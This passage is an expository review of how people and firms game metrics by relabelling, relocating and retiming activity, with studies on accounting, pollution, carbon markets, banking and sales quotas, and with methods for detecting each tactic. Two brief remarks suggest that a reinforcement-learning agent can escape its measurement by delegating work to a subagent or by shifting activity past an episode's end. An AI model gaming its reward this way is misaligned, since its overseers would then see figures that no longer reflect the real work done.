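
Halving the gap between the tax rates halves the number of buyers who cross and cuts the waste by three-quarters, while the government still collects £600,000. When crossing is free, there is no waste, but the count no longer includes any heavy vehicles.

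Whether the 200 buyers in the first row have escaped depends on why the government taxes heavy vehicles. If it wants to reduce wear on the roads, lighter vehicles are an improvement and the tax has partly worked. If it chose weight as a sign of luxury, and the lighter vehicles are just as luxurious, the buyers have left the measured category without giving up what the government meant to tax.

Gillitzer and colleagues show that a government able to set a different tax for every possible product would not want any notches. It could replace the jump with a steep but continuous rise, and some of the people clustered at the line would then choose products in the hole and pay more tax. Real governments can manage only a few rates, so the best available system usually includes a notch. Based on their model, the researchers suggest placing it where few people would jump across, for example at a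 combination of characteristics that hardly anybody wants. They also recommend a smaller gap between the rates than would be best if nobody clustered at the line.

### Ordinary expenses reported as special items

McVay's study of company accounts is a good test of these ideas because managers can relabel an expense without changing anything about the business. A company's income statement subtracts its costs from its sales. Core expenses are the regular costs of making and selling products and running the company. Special items are unusual or infrequent costs, such as closing a factory. Investors use core earnings (sales minus core expenses) to judge how the company is likely to perform, and analysts usually leave special items out of their forecasts.

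Suppose a company has sales of $100 million, core expenses of $90 million and a restructuring charge of $5 million. If a manager moves $1 million of marketing costs into the restructuring charge, core earnings rise from $10 million to $11 million, but total profit is still $5 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission found that Borden, Inc. had included $192 million of marketing expenses in a restructuring charge.

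For a manager, relabelling an expense has an advantage over bringing forward next year's revenue, which is a form of retiming. Revenue reported early is missing from the following year's accounts, but relabelling an expense creates no such shortfall. Relabelling may also attract less attention from auditors, because it does not affect total profit.

McVay looked for the practice in 76,901 firm-years (a firm-year is one company's accounts for one year) between 1989 and 2003. Companies with large special items tend to be doing badly, so she couldn't simply compare companies that reported special items with those that didn't. She instead built a statistical model of what each company's core earnings should have been, using the previous year's core earnings, sales growth, how intensively the company used its assets, and its accruals (the gap between reported profit and cash received). She estimated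 the model separately for each industry and year.

Companies with larger special items had core earnings above the model's prediction, as they should have if managers were relabelling expenses. On average, an extra dollar of special items went with about 2.2 cents of unexplained core earnings, and McVay concludes that about 2.2 per cent of reported special items were ordinary expenses. Across the whole sample, this comes to $287,000 per firm-year, or about half a cent per share. For companies with special items worth at least 5 per cent of sales, it is $1.66 million, or nearly three cents per share.

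A company that closes a bad factory might also see its core earnings improve, so McVay checked what happened a year later. A real improvement should last, but ordinary expenses come back. In the example above, core earnings would return to $10 million in the second year if the manager had only relabelled the marketing costs, and would stay at $11 million if the company had become more efficient. Across the whole sample, the unexplained earnings fell the following year, but by less than half of the original amount. The reversal was larger for companies that reported no special items in the second year, while those that reported more special items had none on average. One would expect this if managers relabelled expenses again whenever they had the chance. Eastman Kodak, for example, reported "nonrecurring" losses in ten years out of twelve.

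In her most direct test, McVay read the accounts of a smaller sample of large American companies with large special items, covering 190 firm-years from 1996 to 2000. She separated charges that could easily hide ordinary expenses, such as restructuring and merger costs, from those that could not, such as losses on selling a building or other asset. An extra dollar of the first kind was associated with about 27 cents of unexplained core earnings, which partly reversed the next year. For the second kind, the figure was about 2 cents, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

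Managers should also relabel more expenses when they have more to gain from it, and the effect was stronger at companies that had matched analysts' earnings forecasts exactly or beaten them by one cent. Among fast-growing companies in this position, for which missing a forecast can be very damaging, the estimated share of special items that were really ordinary expenses rose to 16.2 per cent.

The main weakness is the model of expected earnings. It includes the current year's accruals, and some special items are accruals, which could bias the result. When McVay took accruals out, the result for the full sample changed sign, so that companies with larger special items had lower core earnings than the model predicted. She argues that without accruals the model doesn't adequately account for how badly these companies were doing. The small sample still showed the expected pattern, but the initial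 rise in core earnings was only weakly significant.

A later paper, *Classification Shifting*, addresses another possible explanation, that struggling companies temporarily cut spending in the year they report special items. It controls for managers' decisions about discretionary spending and inventory, and still finds relabelling in data from 1990 to 2010. Together, these studies make a good case that some managers relabel expenses. The average of 2.2 per cent is much less certain, because it depends on the model and because, as McVay notes, her method misses expenses that managers relabel every year.

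### The trace that relabelling leaves in data

When people relabel an activity, the counted category shrinks and a neighbouring category grows by a similar amount, so the total hardly changes. In the vehicle example, the number of heavy vehicles falls from 400 to 200 and the number of light ones rises from 200 to 400. A government that published only the first figure would appear to have halved the number of heavy vehicles.

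Looking for this pattern requires data on the neighbouring category, which whoever designed the metric may have had no reason to collect. The figures for the two categories must also measure the same thing. McVay could compare core expenses with special items because both are in dollars and appear in the same accounts. If there is a numerical threshold, a cluster of figures just on the favourable side and a gap just on the other are further evidence, and both are visible without data from before the rule.

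Two categories can also move in opposite directions for unrelated reasons, as research on American hospitals illustrates. The US government penalises hospitals if too many patients return for another inpatient stay within 30 days of going home. Instead of readmitting a returning patient, a hospital can keep them under "observation", which counts as outpatient care even if they stay overnight. After the policy began, readmissions fell and observation stays rose.

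Zuckerman and colleagues (2016), in *Readmissions, Observation, and the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program*, tested whether relabelling explained the fall in readmissions. If it did, the hospitals with the largest drops in readmissions should also have had the largest increases in observation stays, but the researchers found no significant link. Later studies disagree about how reassuring this is. Some counted every return to hospital, including observation stays and emergency visits, and found that total returns improved less than the readmission rate did. Counting every return is a sensible check because moving a patient from one label to the other can't change the total.

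### When reclassification corrects an error

The same pattern will appear when someone corrects labels that were wrong. A hospital may have been admitting patients who needed only a few hours of observation, and a company may have been reporting a one-off legal settlement as an ordinary cost. A programmer who marks a test as an expected failure may be recording a known bug or hiding a new one. Treating every reclassification as an escape would discourage people from fixing mistakes.

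One way to tell the difference is to look at the direction of the changes. Careless mistakes should occur in both directions, so an honest review would move some items into the counted category as well as out of it. McVay cites Kinney and Trezevant, who found that managers are far more likely to show special items separately on the income statement when the items reduce profit than when they increase it. She also describes how IBM used gains from asset sales to reduce its reported ordinary expenses, when it should have reported the gains separately. IBM's relabelling went in the opposite direction from Borden's, but both made core earnings look better.

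Timing and incentives also help show whether a new label is a correction. A correction should not depend on whether a company is one cent away from its forecast, and it should apply to earlier years too. If a hospital decides that a certain kind of patient needs only observation, it should be willing to recalculate its old readmission rate using the new definition. That will lower the earlier figure too, so part of the apparent improvement will disappear.

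One can also follow the relabelled items over time, as McVay did. A cost that really was unusual should not come back the next year. This test means waiting for the next year's figures, and it works less well if the manager can relabel the same cost again.

The most direct method is to give a sample of cases to reviewers who have no stake in the result and don't know which label each case received. The hospital was probably correcting an error if independent doctors would have put most of the relabelled patients under observation, and probably wasn't if they would have admitted them. If the reviewers often disagree with each other, as Weisbach would expect for securities that combine features of debt and equity, the category may have no correct boundary to restore. Courts sometimes deal with such cases by looking at an arrangement's substance instead of its form.

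## Relocating: moving activity to an unmeasured place or entity

Relocating changes where an activity happens or who is responsible for it, but not how it is described. If a company sells a coal-fired power station, the station burns the same coal and produces the same smoke the next day, but a metric of the company's total emissions no longer includes it.

### Where activity goes, and the rules that invite it

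Activity can move to another territory, as when a manufacturer shifts production from a state that charges for carbon emissions to one that doesn't. It can also stay in the same place but move to another legal entity, as when a bank transfers loans to a separate company. Or it can move to another part of the same organisation or system, as when a school moves a pupil to another school because the pupil is likely to fail an exam.

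Activity can move to an unmeasured place when a rule stops at a border. Suppose a central bank limits mortgages to 90 per cent of a home's value. *The fundamental principles of financial regulation*, a report that Charles Goodhart co-wrote during the financial crisis of the late 2000s, points out that borrowers can avoid such a limit by arranging the loan abroad. Several European countries discourage this by letting a lender repossess a home only if its loan is the first recorded against the property in a national register. A foreign lender outside the register would have no claim on the house.

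Moving activity to another legal entity is easiest when each entity reports only for itself. Accountants partly address this through consolidation, adding a subsidiary's figures to its parent's, but a company can sometimes arrange for the new owner to fall outside the group.

Moves within a system tend to happen where responsibility ends at a handover. For example, the hospitals that kept patients waiting in ambulances benefited because the four-hour clock covered only time inside the department.

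Exemptions for small or outside parties make all of these moves easier. California's carbon market, for instance, covers industrial plants that emit at least 25,000 tonnes of greenhouse gases a year. A plant that emits 40,000 tonnes is covered, but if its owner splits the work equally between two plants, neither is. A firm can use a contractor for the same purpose, and in reinforcement learning an AI agent can use a subagent, a helper program that takes on part of its task.

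### Goodhart's boundary problem

Goodhart (2008), in *The Boundary Problem in Financial Regulation*, argues that effective regulation penalises firms inside the regulated sector relative to those just outside it, so business flows outwards. An appendix to *The fundamental principles of financial regulation* gives the argument in more detail:

1. An effective rule stops banks from doing what they would otherwise choose to do, which often lowers their return on capital.
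2. Similar businesses outside the rule now offer better returns than those inside.
3. Business moves outside, and the regulated banks set up connected operations there so as not to lose it.
4. In a crisis the flow reverses. People who lent to unregulated firms withdraw their money and put it in the protected banks, and the unregulated firms have to sell assets in a hurry.

A simplified example shows how large the incentive can be. Suppose loans earn 6 per cent a year and all lenders can borrow at 5 per cent. A regulator requires banks to fund a minimum share of their loans with capital, which is their owners' money and absorbs losses before depositors suffer any. The regulator then raises the minimum from 8 to 10 per cent.

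| Who holds $100 of loans | Owners' money | Interest paid on the rest | Profit | Return to owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank under the old rule | $8 | $4.60 | $1.40 | 17.5% |
| Bank under the new rule | $10 | $4.50 | $1.50 | 15% |
| Lender outside the rule | $4 | $4.80 | $1.20 | 30% |

The owners can double their return by moving the loans outside the rule, but in practice investors would want a higher rate of interest to lend to a firm with so little capital. If they charge 5.75 per cent, the outside lender's return falls to 12 per cent and the advantage disappears. Investors have less reason to charge more if a bank promises to support the outside lender. This helps to explain why activity so often moves to a connected party rather than an unconnected one.

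Weisbach's theory helps legislators decide where to draw a line, but Goodhart's argument implies that any line that constrains banks, however well drafted, will push some business across it. The appendix even suggests that a rule may be ineffective if regulated firms are not trying to avoid it.

The appendix also considers regulating every financial firm or none, but rejects both options as unworkable. Regulators could instead forbid banks to lend to unregulated firms, but a foreign bank might then lend to them, or hedge funds (lightly regulated investment funds) might jointly set up their own lender.

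It proposes regulating only those institutions whose failure would seriously disrupt an important market, and letting them avoid regulation by shrinking. A fund that shrinks to escape supervision then does roughly what the supervisor wanted. The appendix acknowledges two weaknesses in this solution. Firms will cluster just below any size limit, and many small firms that make the same bet can do as much damage as one large firm.

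### Loans in bank conduits

The appendix's main example is the conduit, a separate company that a bank set up to hold loans and securities. The bank made loans and sold them to the conduit, which borrowed from investors to pay for them. The loans no longer appeared on the bank's balance sheet, so the bank needed less capital.

Suppose a bank has $100 billion of loans and must hold capital equal to 8 per cent of them, or $8 billion. It moves $20 billion of the loans to a conduit and promises to take them back at full price if investors stop lending to the conduit. The required capital falls to $6.4 billion, and the bank pays the other $1.6 billion to its shareholders. The $20 billion of loans then lose a tenth of their value, investors stop lending, and the bank has to take the loans back at full price. After absorbing the $2 billion loss, it has $4.4 billion of capital for $98 billion of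 loans, or about 4.5 per cent. If it had never used the conduit, it would have had $6 billion, or about 6.1 per cent.

Something like this happened in 2007. *The fundamental principles of financial regulation* describes much of the supposed distribution of loans to conduits as "phony", because the risk returned to the main bank as soon as markets turned. Many supervisors seem not to have expected this. According to the report, the banks in the worst trouble had kept, or had to take back, too many securities based on mortgages and other debts. A genuine sale would therefore have protected the bank by passing the loss to the buyer.

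### Polluting plants under new owners

Many companies respond to pressure over their environmental record by selling their most polluting plants. Duchin, Gao and Xu examined 888 such sales, involving 1,105 industrial plants in the United States between 2000 and 2020, in *Sustainability or Greenwashing*. They matched the sales to the Toxic Release Inventory, a government register of how much of each listed chemical a plant releases every year.

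They used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change at comparable unsold plants from the change at the sold plants over the same period. If releases fall by 5 per cent at both, the estimated effect of the sale is zero. In one version, they compared each sold plant with plants in the same industry and state that were not sold during the period.

The sales had no detectable effect on pollution, in total or relative to production, and the new owners did not make more effort to reduce it. Pollution did not fall at the buyers' or sellers' other plants either. Sold plants survived about as long as similar unsold ones, so the sellers do not seem to have been selling off plants that were about to close.

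Duchin and colleagues calculate that their tests could have detected an effect of 2 to 3 per cent of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely releases vary. That could still be a large amount for an ordinary plant, because a few plants release far more than the rest and raise the standard deviation. The average release of a chemical is 16,893 pounds a year, while the median is 483. But the estimates were generally slightly positive, so they do not suggest that the tests missed an improvement.

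The sellers' ESG ratings still improved. Investors often use these ratings, which score companies on environmental, social and governance matters. After a sale, the seller's overall rating rose by about 22 per cent of a standard deviation relative to other firms, and its environmental rating rose by 27 per cent of a standard deviation. Sellers also became about 12 percentage points more likely to tell investors about improvements in their environmental performance. Companies that sold non-polluting assets had no similar gains, so it is unlikely that ratings rise after any sale.

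Sellers also became 4 to 8 percentage points less likely to face enforcement action by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). This is less surprising, since a company with fewer polluting plants has fewer places where inspectors could find a violation.

The timing suggests that many sellers were responding to scrutiny. An environmental incident, such as a fine or public criticism over emissions, nearly doubled the chance that a company would sell a polluting plant. Social or governance incidents had no clear effect. Buyers were 7.9 percentage points more likely than sellers to be private companies and 5.1 points less likely to have an ESG rating. These differences are modest, so many plants must have gone to companies at least as visible as the seller. In those cases the pollution moved from the seller's figures to those of another rated firm.

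### Emissions that moved out of California

Unlike the plants in Duchin and colleagues' study, which changed owners, the plants of companies responding to California's carbon market kept the same owners, who changed which ones they used. Since 2013 the state has required large industrial emitters to hold an allowance for each tonne of greenhouse gas they emit there, but a company needs none for its factories in Texas. California gives some allowances away and auctions others, and companies can trade them.

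Bartram, Hou and Kim (2021), in *Real Effects of Climate Policy*, followed 2,806 plants belonging to 511 listed companies from 2010 to 2015. They used data from 2003 to 2008 to identify companies that had trouble raising money ("financially constrained" firms), so that the carbon market could not have affected the classification.

Constrained firms cut emissions at their Californian plants by 33 per cent relative to plants in other states. Emissions at their plants elsewhere rose by 29 per cent relative to plants whose owners had no presence in California. Bartram and colleagues found no evidence that unconstrained firms changed their emissions in either place.

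Only some firms moved production, because the decision depended on their access to credit. Most of the Californian plants probably remained profitable, and a company that can borrow easily can buy the allowances and keep running every plant that makes money. A company short of funds has to choose between plants, and the cost of allowances can make a Californian plant less profitable than one in another state. Bartram and colleagues put that cost at roughly $20 million for constrained firms with high emissions, equal to about 9 per cent of the average firm's tax bill.

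The details fit this explanation. Constrained firms had more spare capacity and shifted emissions mainly to underused plants that did similar work. They favoured states that were nearby or had weaker regulation. One oil company cut emissions at a large Californian refinery by 8 per cent over three years, while emissions at some of its largest refineries in states such as Louisiana and Texas rose by more than 10 per cent.

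The constrained firms' total emissions rose by as much as 21 per cent, whereas simply moving the same production would have left them roughly constant. One possible reason, based on Bartram and colleagues' model, is that a firm may find it profitable to produce more at a cheaper site than it gave up at the expensive one. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm to the climate whether it comes from Texas or California, so this outcome was worse than no move. The policy would have partly worked if California had only wanted cleaner air in its own cities.

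These percentages come from a fairly small group. Only 70 of the 511 companies had plants both in California and elsewhere, and about half of those were constrained. The main analysis also leaves out electricity companies, which are among the largest emitters.

Other research suggests that electricity companies also relocate emissions, though not always by moving production. *Asset Reallocation under Cap-and-Trade* (2025) finds that American power producers with high carbon costs sold fossil-fuel plants in regulated states and acquired more renewable ones. They also changed their holdings in unregulated states. *California's Cap-and-Trade Program and Emission Leakage in the Western Interconnection* (2024) reports evidence consistent with some "resource shuffling", in which suppliers sell their existing clean electricity to California and send dirtier electricity elsewhere. California's imports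 then look cleaner even if every power station runs as before.

When regulation in one area causes emissions to rise elsewhere, economists call it "leakage". *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (2026), a systematic review, finds that studies of actual markets show leakage through specific channels, including investment in the European Union's market and in China's pilot schemes. It advises governments to assess the risk in their own circumstances, which seems sensible because even in California the response depended on how easily a firm could borrow.

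### Pupils who leave a school's roll

A school can improve its exam results by removing weaker pupils from its roll (its official list of pupils) before the government counts them. In England this is usually called "off-rolling". Suppose a school has 100 pupils in their final year and expects 60 to pass. If it persuades five families to each withdraw a child who is likely to fail, its pass rate rises from 60 per cent to 63.2 per cent (60 out of 95), although no pupil has learned anything more. This is relocating because the pupils would still count if they had stayed on the roll, even though the school has to act before the list closes.

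The effect on the wider figures depends on where the five pupils go. If they join a second school that also has 100 pupils and 60 passes, that school's rate falls to 57.1 per cent and the combined rate for the two schools stays at 60 per cent. If they are educated at home, and the published results leave out such pupils, the second school's rate does not change and the combined rate rises to 61.5 per cent.

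Many pupils change schools for ordinary reasons, such as a family moving house. An inspector could check for other motives by asking who first proposed the move, where the pupil went, and whether departures cluster shortly before the list closes. Alternatively, each school could receive a share of every pupil's results in proportion to the time the pupil spent there. Moving may also harm pupils, since those who leave a few months before an exam can lose a good deal of teaching.

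### The trace that relocating leaves in data

When activity relocates, the measured figure falls and a figure just outside the boundary rises. The second figure often belongs to another organisation, which may not publish it. The Toxic Release Inventory continues to list a plant after it is sold, so Duchin and colleagues could see that pollution had not fallen. With only the sellers' figures, they would have seen a reduction.

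A rise in activity at a connected party is stronger evidence of relocation than a rise somewhere else. For each sale of a polluting asset, Duchin and colleagues compared the real buyer with five other firms in the same industry that had made acquisitions. Firms that already had a supply relationship or joint venture with the seller were 34 per cent more likely to be the buyer. Sellers were also more likely to start doing business with the real buyer after the sale than with the other five firms. The researchers found neither pattern in sales of non-polluting assets.

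Relocation can also distort the comparison used to detect it. Suppose two states each emit 100 tonnes, one introduces a carbon price, and 10 tonnes move to the other. The regulated state now emits 20 tonnes less than its neighbour, but its own emissions have fallen by only 10 and the total has not changed. An evaluator who treats the neighbour as unaffected will count the move twice. It therefore helps that Bartram and colleagues compared the plants receiving the emissions with plants whose owners had no Californian operations.

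Tax researchers face the same problem with the income that moved from the corporate to the individual tax base after the American tax cuts of the late 1980s. In *Shifting and other problems with taxable income elasticity*, Kopczuk (2025) recalls Slemrod's advice to look at the two bases together. Kopczuk suggests adding up tax revenue rather than income, because a dollar of income can be taxed at different rates in different places. He also notes that official data rarely link people to the businesses they own, so the total can be hard to calculate.

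### When a transfer is real

A company that sells a factory can reasonably object that the factory is now someone else's responsibility. Businesses sell plants for many reasons, and a measure of one company's pollution should fall when the company really leaves a polluting industry. Selling may even help in the long run. Duchin and colleagues point out that pressure to sell could lower the price of polluting plants and discourage companies from building them. They found no sign of this, but it might take longer to appear than the period their data cover.

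One test of the objection is whether the seller still buys what the plant makes. Xu, who co-wrote the study, explains in an interview in *The Pollution Shell Game* (Moist, 2025) that losing a plant disrupts a company's production, so sellers look for a buyer they already know and arrange to keep purchasing the output. If a company keeps buying the same chemicals from the plant it sold, its products cause as much pollution as before. A supply contract isn't conclusive, though, because a short one may only give the seller time to find another source, and a seller without one may switch to a supplier that pollutes just as much.

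Another test is who decides how much the plant produces, whether to install cleaner equipment, and when to close it. Some sales can let the seller keep a say in these decisions. For example, the chemical company BASF acquired a factory from Toda Kogyo in 2018 to form a joint venture.

The tests can give different answers. Suppose a company sells a plant outright, along with all responsibility for future fines, but agrees to buy most of its output for 15 years. An investor who wants to know whether the company might have to pay for a chemical spill should accept the lower pollution figure, but a customer who wants to know how much pollution is caused by making the company's products should not.

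For banks, the main question is who will bear the losses, and the answer differed in two episodes of British property lending. When foreign banks financed Canary Wharf, a large office development in London, British regulators were relieved because any losses would fall on other countries' banks. The risk had left their figures along with the lending. In the early 1970s, by contrast, much property lending took place at "fringe" banks outside the regulators' controls. When the property market collapsed in 1973, the Bank of England felt it had to organise a rescue of the sounder fringe banks, even though it had never regulated them. Parliament extended regulation to all banks in 1979.

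## Retiming: moving activity outside the measurement window

A measurement window is the period or moment that a metric covers. The window for the landfill rule is a calendar year, while a shop's annual stocktake may cover a single evening. Retiming moves activity outside the window without changing what it is called or where it happens.

### Suspending, shifting and choosing the clock

Someone can suspend an activity while the measurement takes place and resume it afterwards. A restaurant does this if it keeps its kitchen clean only on the day of the hygiene inspection, and banks do it when they shrink their balance sheets just before a reporting date. Suspension works best when the measurement is taken at a single moment or samples only a few days. The people being judged also need to know the dates in advance and be able to stop and restart with little effort or expense.

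People and firms can also move activity across a deadline. A firm delays activity when it stores its last 20 tonnes of waste until January, and a salesperson brings activity forward by persuading a customer to sign in December instead of January. A hard deadline makes this worthwhile because a single day decides which period an item belongs to, or whether it counts at all. The end of a reinforcement learning episode can be such a deadline.

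Finally, someone may be able to choose when the measured period starts or ends without changing when the activity happens. For example, a repair company might close a complaint before it has fixed the customer's boiler. This is possible whenever the organisation being judged decides when to open or close a case.

Moving activity across a deadline creates a backlog. The amount a firm reports for a year is

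R = A + D₀ − D₁

where A is the amount the firm generates that year, D₀ is what it carried over from the year before, and D₁ is what it pushes into the year after. For the landfill firm, D₁ has to exceed D₀ by 20 tonnes every year, so after five years it has 100 tonnes in its yard, where an inspector can easily find them. Suspension creates no backlog, so the restaurant can repeat its one clean day every year at the same cost.

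### A snapshot compared with an average

Suppose a regulator wants to know a lender's exposure, meaning the amount it would lose if its borrowers failed to repay. The exposure is $500 million on the first 361 days of the year and $400 million on the last four. A year-end snapshot gives $400 million. The daily average, in millions, is

(361 × 500 + 4 × 400) ÷ 365 ≈ 498.9

The table adds a measure that averages the quarter-end snapshots, and a lender that shrinks for the last four days of every quarter. All figures are in millions of dollars.

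| Measure | Lender never shrinks | Shrinks at year-end only | Shrinks every quarter-end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year-end snapshot | 500 | 400 | 400 |
| Average of four quarter-end snapshots | 500 | 475 | 400 |
| Average of all 365 days | 500 | 498.9 | 495.6 |

Taking four snapshots a year instead of one helps only until the lender starts to prepare for all four. A daily average is much harder to move. If the lender cuts its exposure by $100 million on only the four snapshot days, each snapshot falls by $100 million, but the average for the year falls by only about $1.1 million. To lower the average by $100 million, the lender would have to keep its exposure at the lower level all year, which would be a real reduction.

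If a single bad day can ruin the lender, a regulator needs to measure its maximum exposure rather than its average. A lender with an exposure of $5 billion on one day and $500 million on the other 364 has an average exposure of about $512 million.

### Air pollution on days without monitoring

The EPA allowed many American air-quality monitoring sites to measure fine particles only every sixth day, and it published the dates before each year began. Measuring the particles usually means collecting a filter by hand and analysing it in a laboratory. The EPA estimated in 1993 that this cost about $41,000 a year for a site that measured every day and $21,000 for one that measured every sixth day. The EPA requires every county to keep fine particles in its air below national limits. If a county exceeds them, its factories face stricter controls and it may lose federal highway money.

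*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to compare pollution on the monitored day with pollution on the other five days of the six-day schedule. The satellite instrument estimates the quantity of particles in the air from their effect on sunlight, even when the ground monitor is off. In the areas around 1,193 sites on this schedule, pollution was roughly level across the unmonitored days and about 1.6 per cent lower on the monitored day, a gap about as large as the usual difference between weekdays and weekends.

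The response was much larger than average in counties at risk of breaking the rules. The gap exceeded 7 per cent when particle levels in the previous month had been above 15 micrograms per cubic metre, the limit for the long-run average, and disappeared when levels had been far below that limit.

Zou also examined 490 site closures. The EPA's calendar still showed which days would have been monitored, and the gap on those days vanished because pollution rose on them and changed little on the others. This suggests that polluters had been cutting back on monitored days without making up for it later, so some of the improvement was real. If pollution is 100 on five unmonitored days and 98.4 on the one monitored day, the true six-day average is 99.7 but the official average is 98.4, so about a sixth of the apparent improvement is real.

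It is less clear who was responsible. The EPA judges counties, not individual factories, and a factory owner would not normally know last month's readings. Zou suspects that local governments helped to coordinate the cuts. Many issue "Action Day" warnings when they expect bad air, asking residents to drive less and use less energy. These warnings were about 10 per cent more likely to begin on a monitored day. The difference accounts for only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings in the data, and it does not show that officials also approached factories. However, large gaps were more common in counties with many wood-product manufacturers. These manufacturers use only about 60 per cent of their capacity, so they can reschedule production more easily than a power station that runs around the clock.

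The satellite passes at about 10.30 each morning, so its data would miss a factory that waited until evening to pollute. Zou cites other research in which emissions increased after sunset.

Local agencies also operate many of the monitors, which gives them some control over when measurement happens. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested whether monitors were more likely to shut down when the county had issued a pollution alert based on its own forecasts. They tested more than 1,300 monitors and found clusters with suspiciously timed shutdowns in 14 metropolitan areas, so the practice does not appear to be widespread. Shutting down a monitor for this reason would change when pollution is measured rather than when it occurs. It counts as retiming if the rules let an agency choose when to service a monitor and leave the missing days out of the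 average, and as tampering with the measuring device if the rules forbid it.

### When job-training agencies close a case

Under the Job Training Partnership Act, the US government funded local agencies to train people for work and gave awards to agencies with good results. Courty and Marschke (2004), in *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives*, studied how agencies timed their reports of trainees' outcomes to win larger awards.

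Suppose an agency wins an award if at least 60 per cent of the cases it closes by 30 June end with the trainee in work. So far it has closed 100 cases, and 62 of those trainees have jobs. Another ten trainees have finished their courses and are unemployed. Closing their cases would lower the rate from 62 to 56.4 per cent (62 out of 110), so the agency leaves them open until July.

An agency with a rate of 50 per cent has the opposite incentive. It will miss the award whatever it does, so it should close all its unsuccessful cases in June and start the new year without them. An auditor who looked only for suspicious delays would therefore miss these early closures.

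Keeping a file open for another fortnight may make no difference to the trainee. Courty and Marschke therefore asked whether the agencies were only changing their accounts or were also diverting resources, such as staff time, from productive work. They found that the practice harmed the organisation's true goal. One possible reason is that an employee who spends June deciding which files to close has less time to help trainees find jobs.

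### Sales at the end of the fiscal year

Many salespeople earn a bonus if they reach a quota within the fiscal year. Suppose a saleswoman needs $400,000 of orders and has $380,000 with a week to go. If she persuades a customer to place a $30,000 order now instead of next month, she earns the bonus, but the order no longer counts toward next year's quota. A colleague who has already sold $450,000 can't increase his bonus this year, so he may ask his customer to wait until the new year.

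Oyer (1998), in *Fiscal Year Ends and Nonlinear Incentive Contracts*, found that, after adjusting for seasonal variation, manufacturers sell more at the end of the fiscal year, and less at the beginning, than in the middle. Steenburgh (2008), in *Effort or timing*, reproduces Oyer's estimates for three industries. Computer sales were 5.3 per cent higher than usual at year-end and 6.4 per cent lower at the start of the next year. The corresponding figures were 6.2 and 4.1 per cent for optical supplies, and both were a little over 4 per cent for office machines.

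The rises and falls are similar in size, as they would be if salespeople were moving orders from one year to another. But Oyer did not observe the salespeople's contracts, and people who work hard to meet a December quota may simply slow down in January. His earlier working paper, *The Effect of Sales Incentives on Business Seasonality* (1995), reports that prices in many industries are substantially lower near the end of the fiscal year, although price cuts cannot explain the whole pattern.

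Steenburgh had the contracts and monthly sales figures of 2,570 people at one large American manufacturer of office products. He first looked only for year-end effects in the average sales of each sales force. The January fall was larger than the December rise, which seemed to confirm that people were moving orders. But the company also paid quarterly bonuses, and the extra sales in March, June and September had raised his estimate of a normal month. Once he allowed for these bonuses, the fall was only 41 per cent as large as the rise.

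Averages for a whole sales force can still mislead, because one person may bring orders forward while another holds them back. Steenburgh therefore analysed individual records, accounting for how close each person was to the quota. He estimated that orders brought forward from January explained only about 10 per cent of the year-end rise, and he could not rule out zero. He concluded that the bonuses mainly made people work harder.

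This is good evidence about one company, and it weakens the case that Oyer's pattern is mostly retiming. It does not show that salespeople elsewhere cannot move orders. Steenburgh suggests that this company's customers bought when their budgets allowed, which would have left its salespeople little control over dates. Oyer also concludes in a working paper that only some salespeople can influence when their customers buy.

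### Dips, reversals and bunching

Suspension produces a dip at the measured moment and a return to normal afterwards. The official figures cover only the measured moments, so an investigator needs a second source that covers the rest of the time to detect this pattern. A lender's daily accounts would serve the same purpose as Zou's satellite data.

Moving activity across a deadline is easier to detect because ordinary records usually cover the periods before and after it. If people bring activity forward, a spike before the deadline is followed by a dip of similar size. If they delay it, the dip comes first. Extra effort produces a spike without a matching dip. An investigator can therefore distinguish extra effort from retiming by adding up activity on both sides of the deadline. If a company sells $10 million more than usual in December and $8 million less in January, at most $2 million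 of the December increase was new business.

When an organisation chooses the date on which it closes a case, closures may bunch just before a deadline. Bunching alone is weak evidence of retiming, because people also work faster as a deadline approaches. The evidence is stronger if successful cases close just before the deadline and unsuccessful ones just after, or if many customers whose complaints were "resolved" on the final day complain again the following week.

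In *A General Test of Gaming*, Courty and Marschke propose a broader check that compares the correlation between a measure and the organisation's true goal before and after the measure starts to affect rewards. A fall in the correlation suggests gaming, and they found evidence of such a fall in a public-sector organisation. The test can show that a measure has become less informative even when nobody knows how people are manipulating it, but it cannot distinguish retiming from relabelling or relocating. It also requires data on the true goal from before the incentive existed.

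### Seasonal patterns

Activity also rises and falls for reasons unrelated to retiming. Shops sell more before Christmas even without quotas. Companies also choose their fiscal years with the seasons in mind, and many retailers end theirs in January, when stocks are low after the holidays. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, describes an analysis of American public companies from 1989 to 2023 in which sales were higher in the fourth fiscal quarter. Expenses rose by even more, and average earnings were 49.6 per cent lower than in the other three quarters. A rush to meet sales quotas would not explain all of this pattern.

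The best evidence comes from a measurement window that doesn't match any natural cycle. There is no reason to expect weather, traffic or factory shifts to change every sixth day, and because a week has seven days, the monitored day falls on each day of the week in turn. Zou's result is therefore much harder to dismiss than a rise in December sales. Zou also found no six-day pattern around sites that monitored every day, or around more than 800 sites that measured hazardous pollutants with no standard to meet.

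If the window does match a season, a comparison group can help separate seasonal changes from retiming. Steenburgh used independent resellers of the same company's products, who had no quarterly or annual bonus. Their sales also rose at the end of each quarter and fell afterwards, which suggested that the pattern came from customers' buying habits. Another option is to compare companies in the same industry with different fiscal years. If some end their year in June and others in December, a seasonal rise should come in the same month for both, while a response to quotas should follow each company's fiscal year.

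### Whether a change of timing does any harm

Some retiming is nearly harmless. Twenty tonnes of waste do much the same damage in January as in December, and a customer who receives a photocopier two weeks early has no reason to complain. The cuts Zou observed even made the air slightly cleaner on monitored days.

But moving an activity can do more harm than the delay alone. Larkin (2014), in *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives*, studied a leading business software vendor whose commission rates rose as a salesperson sold more. Suppose the rate is 2 per cent on the first $1 million of sales in a quarter and 10 per cent on anything above that. Two $1 million deals earn a salesperson $40,000 if they close in different quarters and $120,000 if they close in the same one. The salesperson could offer the second customer a $50,000 discount to sign early and still earn $115,000. The company would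 then receive $50,000 less for the same software and pay $75,000 more in commission.

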